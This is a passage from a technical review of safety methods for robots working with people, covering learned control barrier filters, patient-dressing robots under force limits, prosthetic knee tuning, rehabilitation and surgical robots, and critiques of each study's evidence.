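As with PUCL, the proof covers only the boundary that the network has learned. Yang and colleagues tested the network on a simulated robot and an obstacle for which they knew the correct barrier. With 800 safe and 800 unsafe examples, all correctly labelled, the network still classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. In those states, the filter could approve a dangerous action that meets its condition. Yang and colleagues therefore claim "empirical safety assurances" rather than a guarantee.

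People will probably supply fewer near-dangerous examples than safe ones, which can make such errors much worse. In the driving task, SECURE still worked with half as many near-dangerous examples as safe ones. With a quarter as many, the network classified every state as safe, and the car crashed in 73.7% of runs, about as often as with no filter.

The researchers also reversed some of the labels and concluded that SECURE is robust to labelling mistakes. With half the labels reversed, only 5.3% of driving runs ended in a collision. This is puzzling, because if the researchers reversed a random half, the labels no longer contained any information about which states were safe. In that case, the low collision rate isn't evidence that the network had learned the right limit. In the block task, reversing 10% of the labels led to more falls (17%) than reversing 50% (3%).

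Two barriers with the same correct boundary can permit different speeds. The training loss depends on the sign of h at the labelled states, but the filter also uses how h changes between them. Suppose one network outputs d − 0.30 and another outputs the cube root of that value. Both classify the same states as safe. With κ at 2 per second and a step of 0.2 seconds, each step must preserve at least 60% of h. At a distance of 0.40 m, the first network lets the hand move 4 cm closer in one step, while the second lets it move 7.8 cm, because the cube root changes slowly until the hand is almost at the boundary.

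Zhang and Tron let users adjust this part of a filter's behaviour. After steering a robot by remote control, the user replays the session and marks how strongly the control device should have pushed back at certain moments. The program then learns how strongly the filter should respond to distance and to approach speed. The designers provide the barrier itself. The device's force only warns the user, and the user's command goes to the robot unchanged, so this system doesn't guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set.

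### When the person moves fast or the camera lags

In the coffee example, the person kept still. If she moves towards the robot at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w, and the permitted speed drops to κ(d − 0.30) − w. At 0.80 m, the limit falls from 1.00 to 0.50 m/s if she approaches at 0.5 m/s. If she approaches at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or more.

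A filter that treats her as stationary would still let the hand move at 1.00 m/s. If it does, and she keeps approaching at 0.5 m/s, the distance between them falls to the 0.30 m limit in about 0.55 seconds. The filter then makes the hand retreat, but too slowly to restore the distance, which shrinks towards 5 cm. If she approached at a steady speed above 0.6 m/s, she would run into the hand.

SECURE may be open to this error. Its state includes the position of the person's arm but not its speed, and Yang and colleagues mention only a model of the robot's own motion for predicting the next state. The physical robot arm received five commands a second, so a person's arm moving at 1.6 m/s could travel 32 cm between commands and skip a thin layer of near-dangerous states. If no safe action exists by then, the published algorithm keeps searching and has no fallback such as an emergency stop.

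A camera delay has a similar effect. If the image is 0.1 seconds old and the next command is 0.2 seconds away, a person moving at 0.5 m/s can come 15 cm closer before the robot responds. The separation-distance formula includes a term for this movement, but a learned barrier doesn't. SECURE's filter is also research software, not a certified safety function.

Better information about the person's motion doesn't entirely remove the problem. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, derived a barrier by hand from the industrial rules on separation distance. The barrier uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close she will come while the robot brakes, and requires that distance to be at least 0.25 m. In a live test with a UR10e arm, the barrier value h still became negative when the person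 moved quickly towards the robot. At times the arm was still moving towards her because it couldn't reverse at once.

The test shows that the mathematical guarantee of safety claimed by Parma and colleagues lapses when no available action can keep h above zero. Unlike SECURE, their controller has a fallback for this case, which is to brake as hard as it can. A conventional separation-monitoring controller assumes that the person always approaches at 1.6 m/s. With the same reaction time and braking, it would let the robot approach at no more than 0.36 m/s from 0.80 m away, and not at all from 0.40 m. This caution slows the robot's work. In a simulation of just over four hours, the conventional controller completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task, compared with 789 for the controller that Parma and colleagues favour.

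The robot can also predict where the person's hand will go and keep further away when the prediction is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recorded hand movements to make these predictions. The minimum distance is still preset, and the network adds a margin that grows with its uncertainty, up to double the original distance. Its predictions one second ahead were off by 7.3 cm on average, compared with more than 18 cm for simpler methods.

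Busellato and colleagues tested the system with a wooden hand on a second robot, then in three runs with a human operator. They report significantly fewer violations of the safety distance than with earlier barrier methods. But the filter's limits aren't hard constraints, because it can relax them, with a penalty, when it can't satisfy them.

The uncertainty estimates are also least reliable for rare movements, which matter most for safety. The network's 99% intervals contained the hand's true position only 97.6% of the time, so the hand fell outside them more than twice as often as expected. Movements in the training recordings averaged about 0.17 m/s, while the wooden hand reached 1.0 m/s. A network that appears well calibrated on mostly slow movements can still underestimate how far a startled person's hand will travel.

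## Robots that dress patients or move their limbs

A robot that dresses someone holds a sleeve that is already around the person's arm, so its designers have to protect the person by limiting force rather than by keeping the robot at a distance. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), Sun, Wang and colleagues built a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm to the shoulder while trying to keep the force on the arm below 5.4 N. The researchers chose that limit themselves, and the robot learned how to stay within it but didn't infer it from anyone's behaviour.

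### Dressing an arm under a force limit

The system has two learned parts, because simulators reproduce the shape of cloth well enough for training but not the forces it exerts on a body. The researchers trained the first part, a policy, by trial and error in simulation on many body shapes, arm poses and garments. It takes depth-camera points outlining the garment, arm and gripper, and outputs a small movement and rotation of the gripper. Its reward is mainly the length of arm the sleeve covers.

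The second part is a neural network that predicts the force on the arm at the next step from the same camera points, the last five force readings and a proposed action. Its training data came from 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. In some trials, the robot replaced about one action in ten with a random one so that the data would cover more kinds of movement.

At each step, the program looks for the action a that solves

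$$\max_a\;\pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(o,F,a)\le\tau$$

Here, o is the camera points, F the recent forces, d the predicted force and τ the limit of 5.4 N. The program samples a set of actions, discards those with a predicted force above τ and executes the remaining action that is most likely under the policy. For example, if the sleeve snags on the elbow, the most likely action may be to keep pulling, at a predicted 8 N, while a less likely action lifts the cuff over the elbow at 4 N. The program discards the pull because it exceeds the limit and executes the lift.

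The force limit is nominally a hard constraint at every step, but the robot can exceed it if the force prediction is wrong or if every sampled action has a predicted force above the limit. In the second case, which occurred in about 4% of steps, the program executes the action with the lowest predicted force.

Ten new people aged 19 to 36 took part in the main study, and the paper doesn't report that any of them had a disability. Each person held one arm still while the robot put on a hospital gown or a cardigan. Each person had 24 trials, covering two garments, two arm poses and three methods with two repeats, for 240 trials in total. A trial ended early if the person asked to stop or the force rose above 15 N. The two baselines were the vision policy alone and the vision policy with random actions mixed in.

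With the force limit, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for each baseline. Sun and colleagues attribute this improvement to fewer snags. The average excess force over 5.4 N was 0.089 N, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 N for the baselines. Participants typically rated the force-limited robot 6 out of 7 for comfort, significantly higher than either baseline.

The average excess is a poor measure of peak force because it spreads any violation over the whole trial. In a 50-second trial, half a second at 14.3 N and a steady pull of 5.49 N both give an average excess of 0.089 N, but they could have very different effects on fragile skin. The robot also measured force at its own wrist, so the readings don't show how the load spread over the arm.

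A simulated comparison supports keeping the force limit outside the policy. The researchers trained another policy with SAC-Lagrangian, the method from the screw-handover study that treats force as an average cost. This policy covered 52% of the arm, compared with 74% for the filtered policy, and its average excess over the force limit was nearly twice as large. It also needed 8,278 training runs in the simulated stand-in for the real world, while the force model needed 225.

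The 5.4 N figure may not suit patients. Sun and colleagues based it on forces in successful trials and on their own judgement that it would be comfortable. It is about a thirtieth of the 160 N that the industrial table allows on a worker's trapped lower arm, so factory limits give almost no guidance here. The researchers expect the force model to work for older people if it is trained on data from older people, but they haven't tested this. The system also requires the person to hold an arm still, which someone with a tremor might be unable to do.

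Constraint inference suits dressing better than picking a screw out of a palm, because pulling harder can free a stuck sleeve. A carer who instead stops and loosens the cuff by hand takes longer, which is evidence of a limit on force. To infer this limit, researchers could record carers with force sensors and assume a reward for dressing quickly.

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a user minds spills, contact in the wrong place and forces above a threshold, typically 10 N. They do this for feeding, drinking and bed-bathing tasks, with both the tasks and the users simulated. The estimates are used as weights in a reward, not as limits.

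### Tuning a prosthetic knee

A powered prosthetic knee acts on its wearer at every step, and a bad setting can cause a fall. Engineers usually control such a knee through its impedance, which determines how strongly it resists being moved. The motor's torque is

$$\tau=K(\theta_e-\theta)-\beta\,\Omega$$

where θ is the knee angle and Ω its speed. The stiffness K pulls the knee towards the angle θ_e like a spring, and the damping β slows it down. A step has four phases, and each phase has its own K, β and θ_e, which makes 12 settings. Specialists often set them by hand. For the tests in *A gait phase prediction model trained on benchmark datasets*, the settings depended on the user's feedback and on a prosthetist and a therapist who watched the user walk.

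Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A New Robotic Knee Impedance Control Parameter Optimization Method*, automate the tuning. After each gait cycle, a reinforcement-learning controller adjusts the settings to reduce two errors in each phase. ΔP is the error in the peak knee angle, and ΔD is the error in how long the phase lasts. The cost of the errors is

$$R=\omega_1(\Delta P)^2+\omega_2(\Delta D)^2$$

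IRL supplies the two weights for each of the four phases. The researchers had previously chosen one pair by trial and error and used it in every phase, although the timing of the knee matters more when the foot has to clear the ground than just before it lands.

The program tunes the knee using initial weights and records the resulting walk. It then looks for the weights that best separate this walk from the desired one, retunes the knee with those weights, and repeats the process. The desired walk is a target profile from published measurements of normal walking, so no therapist or wearer gave a demonstration. The method infers an objective but does not infer any limits.

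The researchers set the safety limit by hand, at 1.5 standard deviations of the normal peak angle in each phase. If normal peaks had a standard deviation of 6°, for example, the knee could miss its target by up to 9°. If the error exceeds the limit, the program resets the settings to their initial values. This rule reacts only after a step, so it doesn't prevent an unsafe one. The initial settings also varied at random between trials, so a real wearer would need a starting point that a prosthetist had already checked.

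The study used a simulated walker and had no human participants. Tuning took an average of 18 updates with the inferred weights and 22 with the best of 14 hand-chosen weightings, and both succeeded every time. The paper reports this as a 22.2% improvement, dividing the 4 updates saved by 18. Relative to the original 22, the saving is 18%. Both averages had standard deviations of about 8 updates, so the advantage is modest. The 18 updates also exclude the search for the inferred weights, which took about four rounds of tuning, although trying 14 hand-chosen weightings takes effort too.

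In a companion study, *Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) recorded three people without disabilities walking on a treadmill with a prosthetic knee attached through an adapter. In one condition, a screen showed them how long they were standing on the prosthetic leg. The weight IRL gave to angle relative to timing fell by 42%, 29% and 28% for the three wearers when they had the screen. The researchers conclude that IRL captured a change in the joint objective of the person and the knee. If so, an objective learned from a wearer may not apply once her attention shifts.

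A large weight on angle may mean that the angle was far from its target, not that the wearer cared about it. The method chooses the weights that make the recorded walk score as much worse than the target as possible. With a single recorded walk, the published formula weights each error in proportion to the gap between the recording and the target. The researchers also tuned the knee separately for each condition, so the wearer's attention wasn't the only thing that changed.

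The choice of target matters as much as the weights. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, argue that a prescribed profile isn't realistic for different users and tasks. They had the prosthetic knee copy the motion of the wearer's other knee, and tested this on two able-bodied people. But a wearer with arthritis in the other knee might not want the prosthesis to copy its motion. Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, also tuned a prosthetic knee while people walked on it. They used ordinary reinforcement learning with a built-in constraint, and significantly reduced the tuning time. Tuning a prosthesis while someone wears it is therefore feasible, but Liu and colleagues list testing their IRL version on physical devices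 as a next step.

### A workspace calculated for one body

A rehabilitation robot that guides a patient's hands must keep them within a region they can reach. Miao, Min and colleagues (2024) calculate this region for each patient in *Integrating subject-specific workspace constraint and performance-based control strategy in robot-assisted rehabilitation*. Other designers copy the range of the patient's healthy arm, which can strain the weaker one, or use a small standard region for everyone, which is safer but may leave the patient with too little exercise.

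The robot has two handles, which the person moves in mirror image. The program uses a model of the arm with seven joint movements to calculate every position each hand can reach, then converts these positions into a workspace for the handles. The constraint comes from body measurements and geometry, not from demonstrations.

Near the edge of the workspace, the robot pushes the handle back with a force that rises towards the boundary. If the force rises too abruptly, the movement feels jerky, and if it begins too early, it restricts the exercise. The program therefore learns from each person's movements how gently to enforce the boundary, but it does not learn where the boundary should be. The person moves the handles along the boundary, and the program changes the force slightly after each round. It stops when the person's distance from the boundary is, on average, within 30 mm of the distance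 at which the force curve bends most sharply. This took roughly ten rounds.

The printed model also places each shoulder joint at 0.179 times the person's height from the middle of the body, which may be a misprint. For the participants, who were about 1.77 m tall, this would put the shoulder joints 63 cm apart, far more than is normal for a man. If the program used this figure, each workspace would lie roughly 10 cm too far out, and the push would begin too late on the outer side.

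Two healthy men tested the system. Their movements settled near the intended distance from the boundary, which shows that the force adjustment works for people with normal arm control. Miao and colleagues did not measure pain or fatigue. They expect the system to suit patients too, because engineers could adapt the arm model using a standard clinical score of movement after a stroke. But a geometric model calculates where the bones allow a hand to go, and a patient with stiff muscles may find much of that region painful, so the model gives an outer limit at best.

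### The case against trial and error on a patient

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Impedance Control for Force Tracking in Multi-Mode Robotic Back Massage*, give three objections to learning by trial and error when a robot presses on someone's back. These objections are relevant here because geometry can't find the painful region, so a designer might let the robot explore cautiously and learn from the patient's reactions.

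Reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice, and practice in simulation doesn't fully prepare a robot for a particular patient's breathing and anatomy. The robot would have to finish learning on the patient, and some of the actions it tried would be dangerous.

Exploration can also produce settings that no engineer would choose, such as negative damping, which adds energy to a movement instead of removing it. If a controller behaves like a mass of 1 kg with a damping of −10 kg/s, any small movement grows 2.7-fold every tenth of a second unless something opposes it. Xu and colleagues warn that the resulting vibration could injure the ribs or spine.

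The last objection is that, according to the paper, a deep network can update a control loop only 10 to 30 times a second. At 20 updates a second, a massage head that presses inwards at 0.1 m/s moves 5 mm between commands. If it meets a rib with a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre, the force rises by 50 N before the robot can respond.

These arguments come from earlier literature, not from the massage study's results. Xu and colleagues propose a damping rule that involves no learning. It kept the typical force error below 0.42 N, but they tested it only on a simulated back. They also mention a rehabilitation system that learned during use, adjusting stiffness and exercise time based on patients' movements and physiological signals. That system made movement smoother.

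The dressing robot takes 0.065 seconds to choose an action, or about 15 actions a second, which Xu and colleagues would consider too slow. The delay matters less here than it would in contact with a rib, because cloth stretches and a sleeve moves slowly. In the prosthetic knee, learning changes the settings only once per gait cycle, while the impedance formula controls the torque continuously. A slow learning algorithm can therefore safely adjust a fast conventional controller, provided that the controller accepts only settings within fixed bounds. Such bounds would also exclude negative damping.

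They would not remove the need to practise on a person, and constraint inference that relies on trial policies also requires such practice. The dressing robot's designers reduced this practice by training in simulation, but they still had the robot try random actions on volunteers to learn about force. Someone who can feel the pull and say "stop" can reasonably agree to that, but a patient with no feeling in the arm would not notice the danger.

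### Learning from therapists

Therapists have already learned from years of handling patients, so a robot that learns from their demonstrations could spare a new patient much of the risk of trial and error. In *Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training*, Loh, Crocher and colleagues (2026) observe that rehabilitation robots have yet to show significant benefits over conventional treatment. They suspect this is because robots represent the personal interaction between therapist and patient poorly and offer too little variety in practice.

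Their program learns how much torque a therapist applies to a patient's joints for each position and movement of the arm. It represents a few demonstrations as clusters of data, described from several reference points, such as the start and the target of a reach. When the target moves, the program shifts and recombines the clusters to predict the therapist's torques for the new reach. The researchers recorded 14 pairs of people in three tasks with six variations each, which makes this the most substantial of these studies of physical therapy.

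The pairs were mock therapists and patients, however. Mock patients can pretend to be weak, but they don't have sore shoulders for a therapist to protect. The method is also imitation, not IRL, so it reproduces what the therapist did without inferring a goal or a limit. If a therapist pushes less at 100° than at 80°, the robot will too, but the method can't determine whether she was protecting the shoulder or letting the patient do the work.

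*Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (2025) separates the therapist's corrections from the patient's own effort. The therapist and the patient each hold a robot, and the therapist's corrective forces travel to the patient's side. The program reduces these corrections to a few points that the path should pass through. In one exercise, two points were enough to guide the patient around a triangle. The recording shows precisely where the therapist stepped in and where she wanted the arm to go, but not which positions she considered dangerous.

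In *Passive Exercise Adaptation for Ankle Rehabilitation Based on Learning Control Framework*, a clinician demonstrates the movement by guiding the robot's platform by hand while the patient's foot is strapped into it. The recorded path therefore reflects the resistance of that ankle on that day. The robot later repeats and adapts the movement, and a separate emergency path can replace it. The system's designers supply this emergency path, just as the designers of the dressing and knee systems supply the protections in theirs.

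IRL has been used in work with therapists and patients, but not for dressing patients or moving their limbs. *Introducing CARESSER* describes a robot that infers a reward from how a therapist gives social help to a patient who is playing a game. Its designers chose IRL because the right reward depends on both the patient's needs and the therapist's way of working, which makes it hard to write down. The same reasoning applies to moving a limb, but errors there can cause injuries, such as a dislocated shoulder, that bad advice in a game can't.

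*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) used IRL to infer rewards from the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries. The patients sat on a plate that measured where their weight rested, and a physician told them which way to move. The researchers divided the plate into a 100-by-100 grid and inferred a reward from each recording. Each of the six experiments had one session with electrical stimulation through the skin and one without, so the data show how movement changes when a patient's condition changes. The inferred rewards describe the patients' movements but don't set limits for a machine.

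*AR3n* (2023) treats the need for expert demonstrations as a weakness of IRL in rehabilitation and trains its robot without human participants. This saves therapists' time and avoids exposing patients to the robot's exploration during training. However, the designers must then specify how much help is right, a judgement that a therapist's demonstrations could supply.

### Why a patient's limit won't stay still

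The healthy volunteers in the ETH experiment differed from one another, but a patient also changes from week to week. A therapist raising a patient's arm after shoulder surgery might always stop exactly where pain begins.

| Session | Angle where pain begins | Error if the robot allows 110° |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, rested | 80° | 30° too far |
| Week 1, tired | 70° | 40° too far |
| Week 3, after a bad night | 65° | 45° too far |
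| Week 6 | 110° | none |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm and PUCL both treat every demonstrated position as permitted. From these four sessions, either method would allow at least 110°, the limit on the patient's best day. More sessions can't correct the error, because a new recording can raise the highest demonstrated angle but never lower it.

An engineer could add pain and fatigue to the state so that the limit can depend on them. With three levels of pain, three of fatigue and six weeks of recovery, there are 54 combinations. Ten demonstrations of each would mean 540 from one patient, whose condition would have changed long before the last one. A neural network could estimate the limit for some of the missing combinations, but only if someone had recorded pain and fatigue during the demonstrations. Using only the latest session keeps the limit current, but a handful of demonstrations can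 easily produce false limits. A robot that stops too early because of them may slow the patient's recovery.

Patients recover partly without treatment after a stroke. Huang and Krakauer (2009), in *Robotic neurorehabilitation*, write that conventional therapy appears to reduce impairment little beyond what spontaneous biological recovery achieves. A limit learned in the first weeks can therefore become outdated even if the robot has done nothing to aid recovery.

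A different problem arises when a therapist deliberately moves a limb past the point of comfort. Suppose pain begins at 80° and she holds the arm at 90° for ten seconds to stretch a stiff joint. This is safe because she watches the patient's face throughout and is ready to let go, but a recording of joint angles doesn't capture that. A learner trained only on joint angles will mark 90° as safe, and the robot may hold the arm there for a minute.

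A patient may also put in less effort than she could. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* describes a robot that helps people walk on a treadmill with a simulated impairment. The robot minimises a weighted sum of the walking error and its own assistance. Experiments with unimpaired people confirmed that the robot has to reduce its help faster than the person reduces their effort, or it stops challenging them.

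Constraint inference can easily misread a therapist who reduces her help so that the patient works harder. If she pushes with 10 N in the first session and 4 N in the fifth, an algorithm that assumes a reward for finishing the movement quickly may infer a force limit of 4 N to explain the slower movement. Her real reward is how well the patient moves months later, which can't be observed in a single session.

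The studies above provide little data for distinguishing these cases. Sun and colleagues asked volunteers about comfort, but they used the answers to evaluate the robot, not to set its force limit, and the volunteers were young. *Research on adaptive impedance control technology of upper limb rehabilitation robot* varied how much the "affected" arm took part in an exercise, but its only participant was a healthy 24-year-old man.

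*Human Factor Engineering Research for Rehabilitation Robots* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies from 2011 to 2022 and classed only two as work on safety. One of the two described a controller that adjusts its force in real time to the physical state of the impaired limb, using rules that its designers wrote. None of the 21 studies used questionnaires, a simple way to learn what causes patients pain.

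*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators, an inverse reinforcement learning approach* used error-related potentials, which are brain signals that appear when a person notices a mistake, to help learn which paths of a robot arm the person preferred. During therapy, a similar signal could show when a patient who can't easily speak or press a button objects to a movement. The therapist would still need to tell the robot which of those movements to stop and which to continue despite the discomfort.

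## Surgical robots trained on surgeons' demonstrations

A patient under general anaesthetic can't wince or tell a robot to stop, so the surgical team or the robot's designers have to set every limit that protects her. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) present the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy (SSP), a safety filter for robots that do tasks such as picking up a needle. The filter keeps the instrument near positions recorded in demonstrations and out of zones that engineers mark by hand.

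### Predicting how the instrument moves

To check an action, the filter needs to know what the action will do. Hu and colleagues learn this from demonstrations with a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network that outputs how fast the state is changing:

$$\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a+\varepsilon$$

The state s is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, and a is the commanded velocity. The network learns f, the movement without a command, and g, the effect of the command. ε is the model's error. In training, a program starts from a recorded state, adds up the predicted changes over ten steps and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to the recording. Each task had 100 demonstrations of 100 steps.

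Because the command a appears in the equation only as a multiplier, the barrier condition from the coffee study becomes a linear inequality. A standard solver can then take milliseconds to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes.

Hu and colleagues give the complexity of tissue as a reason to learn the model from data, but the model's state includes no information about tissue. A robot using this model can't predict that pulling on a fold of tissue will drag an artery along.

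### Which limit comes from the demonstrations

Hu and colleagues call the two limits "behavioral" and "spatial". Each has its own barrier function:

$$b_{\text{behavioral}}(s)=d^2-\lVert s-s_{\text{near}}\rVert^2,\qquad b_{\text{spatial}}(x)=\lVert x-x_c\rVert^2-r^2$$

The behavioral limit keeps the state s within a distance d of the nearest demonstrated state, s_near. The spatial limit keeps the tip's position x outside a sphere with centre x_c and radius r, and a similar formula applies to cylinders. The researchers chose d, x_c and r themselves, so the demonstrations determine only where the behavioral region lies.

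That makes the behavioral limit partly learned, but it isn't constraint inference. The limit is meant to keep the instrument where the neural ODE has training data and is likely to be accurate. The method assumes no reward, so it can't distinguish a dangerous position from one that nobody needed to visit.

Hu and colleagues set d to 0.5 but don't give a unit, and the state mixes positions with angles. If the positions are in metres, the tip could stray half a metre from the demonstrations, which is more than the full length of two of the three paths in their path-following test. The limit would then hardly ever take effect. They report no test with the behavioral limit switched off, so its contribution to safety is unknown.

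At each step, the solver applies both limits together, with an allowance for the model's errors. Suppose the tip is heading straight for a zone at speed v and is a distance h away. If the model's speed predictions can be wrong by E_v and its position predictions by E_x, the condition is roughly

$$v\le\gamma\,(h-E_x)-E_v$$

where γ plays the same role as κ in the coffee example. With γ at 10 per second, E_v at 10 mm/s and E_x at 1 mm, the permitted speed reaches zero 2 mm before the zone. A less accurate model makes the robot stop earlier.

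Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe, but the proof assumes that the real errors never exceed the allowance. They set the allowance to the largest error they measured, which a later run can exceed. If engineers take the largest error from 60 runs, the next run under the same conditions has a 1 in 61 chance of a larger error.

The two limits can also conflict. If the demonstrated paths run through the middle of a new zone with a radius of 40 mm, the tip has to move at least 40 mm away from them to get around it. If d is below 40 mm, no route satisfies both limits. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do when the solver finds no permitted action.

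### Results in simulation and on a research robot

The main tests used SurRoL, an open-source simulator of surgical tasks. The robot had to reach a needle, pick up a needle, retrieve gauze or move a block between pegs, with a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone in the way. The demonstrations also came from SurRoL, and Hu and colleagues don't say that surgeons provided them.

They added the filter to three policies. The first followed a planned path, the second imitated the demonstrations, and the third, called DEX, used reinforcement learning guided by the demonstrations. Each policy had 60 trials for each of the eight combinations of task and zone. The table shows the average across combinations, with the worst result in brackets. A safe completion is a task finished without a collision.

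| Policy | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Safe completions, no filter | Safe completions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 87% | 3% (17%) | 6% | 68% |
| Imitation | 87% | 7% (18%) | 10% | 41% |
| DEX | 69% | 0% (0%) | 24% | 77% |

The filter had no collisions in 480 trials with DEX, which suggests a true collision rate below about 0.6% in these simulated tasks. The other two policies still collided in some trials with the filter, so at least one assumption of the proof must have failed in those trials. A positive average safety margin does not confirm that the robot stayed within its limits, although Hu and colleagues cite it as confirmation. The imitation policy had a positive average margin in the gauze task with the cylinder but collided in 18% of trials.

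Avoiding the zones also lowered success rates. DEX picked up the needle in 94% of trials without a zone, but in about 74% with a zone and the filter. The imitation policy's success rate fell from 99% to 12% on the same task, though it mostly avoided collisions. A likely reason is that the filter pushed the instrument off the demonstrated paths and into positions where an imitating policy has few examples to follow.

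Without a filter, the imitation policy entered the zone in at least 97% of needle-picking trials, so the demonstrated paths evidently ran through it. A method that learned constraints from those demonstrations would have marked the space as safe, so the researchers had to specify the zones themselves.

Hu and colleagues then moved the learned model and policy to a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. In ten trials of picking up needles and gauze, DEX entered the no-go zone every time without the filter and never with it. As in the tofu-cutting test, ten trials without a collision are weak evidence of a low collision rate. The robot also drove a needle through a practice board and followed a cutting path on a model lung. With the filter on, it left the cutting path to avoid a sphere with a radius of 90 mm, which represented a region of blood vessels, and then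 returned to the path. None of the tests used human or animal tissue.

The spatial limit applies only to the instrument's tip. Its shaft, or a needle in its grip, could still pass through the zone.

### Helping a surgeon without a learned limit

SSP's zones protect the patient's anatomy, but a robot at an operating table may also work within reach of the surgeon's hands. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a robot in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*. During a long row of stitches, an assistant usually grasps the loose thread after each stitch, pulls it taut and releases it. The researchers taught this job to a low-cost arm with two webcams.

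One person gave all 160 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied. The demonstrations contained less than an hour of movement in total. Another person handled the needle and thread. The researchers trained four imitation policies and tested each one 20 times on a silicone pad with a stationary thread.

| Policy | Grasped the thread | With an unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
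| ACT | 50% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% |
| π₀ | 75% | 50% |

The two most robust policies, SmolVLA and π₀, had already learned from large collections of images, text and robot data. The gap between 50% and 75% in the first column is only five grasps and could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19). Most failures came from misjudging the thread's depth. With an unfamiliar background, Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of trials, a category that includes drifting to an unrelated part of the workspace. Drifting near a surgeon's hands would be more serious than missing a grasp.

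In the live trial, a surgeon sewed five rows of five stitches on the silicone with π₀ as the assistant. Unlike in the earlier tests, the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. The robot succeeded on 23 of the 25 stitches (92%) but completed only three of the five rows. In the other two, the gripper was so far off target on the last stitch that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct the robot by hand. At a success rate of 92% per stitch, the robot would complete a row of 20 stitches without a failure about 19% of the time.

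The robot didn't learn any constraint, and the paper describes no safety filter or force limit. The surgeon was protected because the robot handled only the thread while the surgeon drove the needle, and because the surgeon could notice and correct mistakes. That may be reasonable for a small arm and a silicone pad. But in an operation, the surgeon would be watching the wound with both hands occupied, and the robot could pull a stitch through fragile tissue.

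Constraint inference would suit a tension limit here for the same reason as in dressing, since keeping the thread looser slows the surgeon down. But the recordings contain only camera images and joint positions, with no force measurements. Wang and colleagues also point out that silicone doesn't reproduce the mechanics of tissue, so a study of tension would need biological tissue.

### Limits from a single demonstration

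A simpler way to get limits from demonstrations is to take them directly from a recording. Kawaharazuka, Okada and Inaba (2024) did this in *Robotic Constrained Imitation Learning for the Peg Transfer Task*. Peg transfer is a standard exercise in keyhole surgery in which a trainee moves rubber objects between pegs inside a box while watching through a single camera, which makes depth hard to judge.

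An operator first did the task once, slowly and carefully, controlling two robot arms through handheld devices. A program divided the recording into eight phases, starting a new phase whenever both forceps paused or either one opened or closed. It then limited the forceps' height in each phase to the range between their starting and ending heights. For example, if the forceps descended from 40 mm to 10 mm above the board, the program allowed heights between 10 and 40 mm in that phase.

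The operator then gave 12 more demonstrations with these limits in place. If the forceps went too high or too low, the handheld device pushed back with a force proportional to the error. The heights varied less than in 12 demonstrations without limits. A network trained on the constrained demonstrations picked up the object and passed it between the forceps in all 15 attempts, but failed at some of the final placements. A network trained on the unconstrained demonstrations often failed to pick up the object.

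The limits improved the training data, but the paper doesn't describe enforcing them when the robot worked alone, so they weren't a safety filter. A single recording also can't show whether a height was necessary or was only where the operator happened to pause. Kawaharazuka and colleagues doubt that one demonstration is enough. People also still had to choose the variables and the rules for dividing the phases.

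An older study did enforce a learned region while the robot worked. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) used a one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained on examples of a single kind, to draw a boundary around the demonstrated states. The robot treated everything outside the boundary as possibly unsafe. Near the boundary, it made a tiny random movement and checked whether this took it further inside. If not, it reversed direction. If it couldn't recover, it stopped.

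In a test, a da Vinci robot followed a line on gauze while a platform moved the gauze unpredictably. A deviation of more than 4 mm counted as a collision.

| | Completed | Stopped early | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| With the learned region | 52% | 36% | 12% |

The demonstrations came from a preprogrammed controller on stationary gauze, not from a surgeon. Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never violates a constraint if the learned region contains no unsafe states and the state changes only in proportion to the robot's own movements. The second condition did not hold on the moving platform, because the gauze shifted even when the robot kept still. It would not hold in a patient either, because of breathing and heartbeat.

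### Why surgical caution is hard to infer

Tissue also moves when someone pulls on it. Suppose engineers locate an artery on a scan and mark a no-go zone extending 5 mm from its centre. If an assistant then pulls the tissue 8 mm to the side, the artery's centre ends up 3 mm outside the zone. A region learned in fixed coordinates would have the same problem. Constraint inference often needs a simulator to try out policies, but simulators don't fully solve this problem. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes earlier work in which a policy trained in a tissue simulator cut accurately, but sometimes caused entanglement or unwanted deformation on a real robot.

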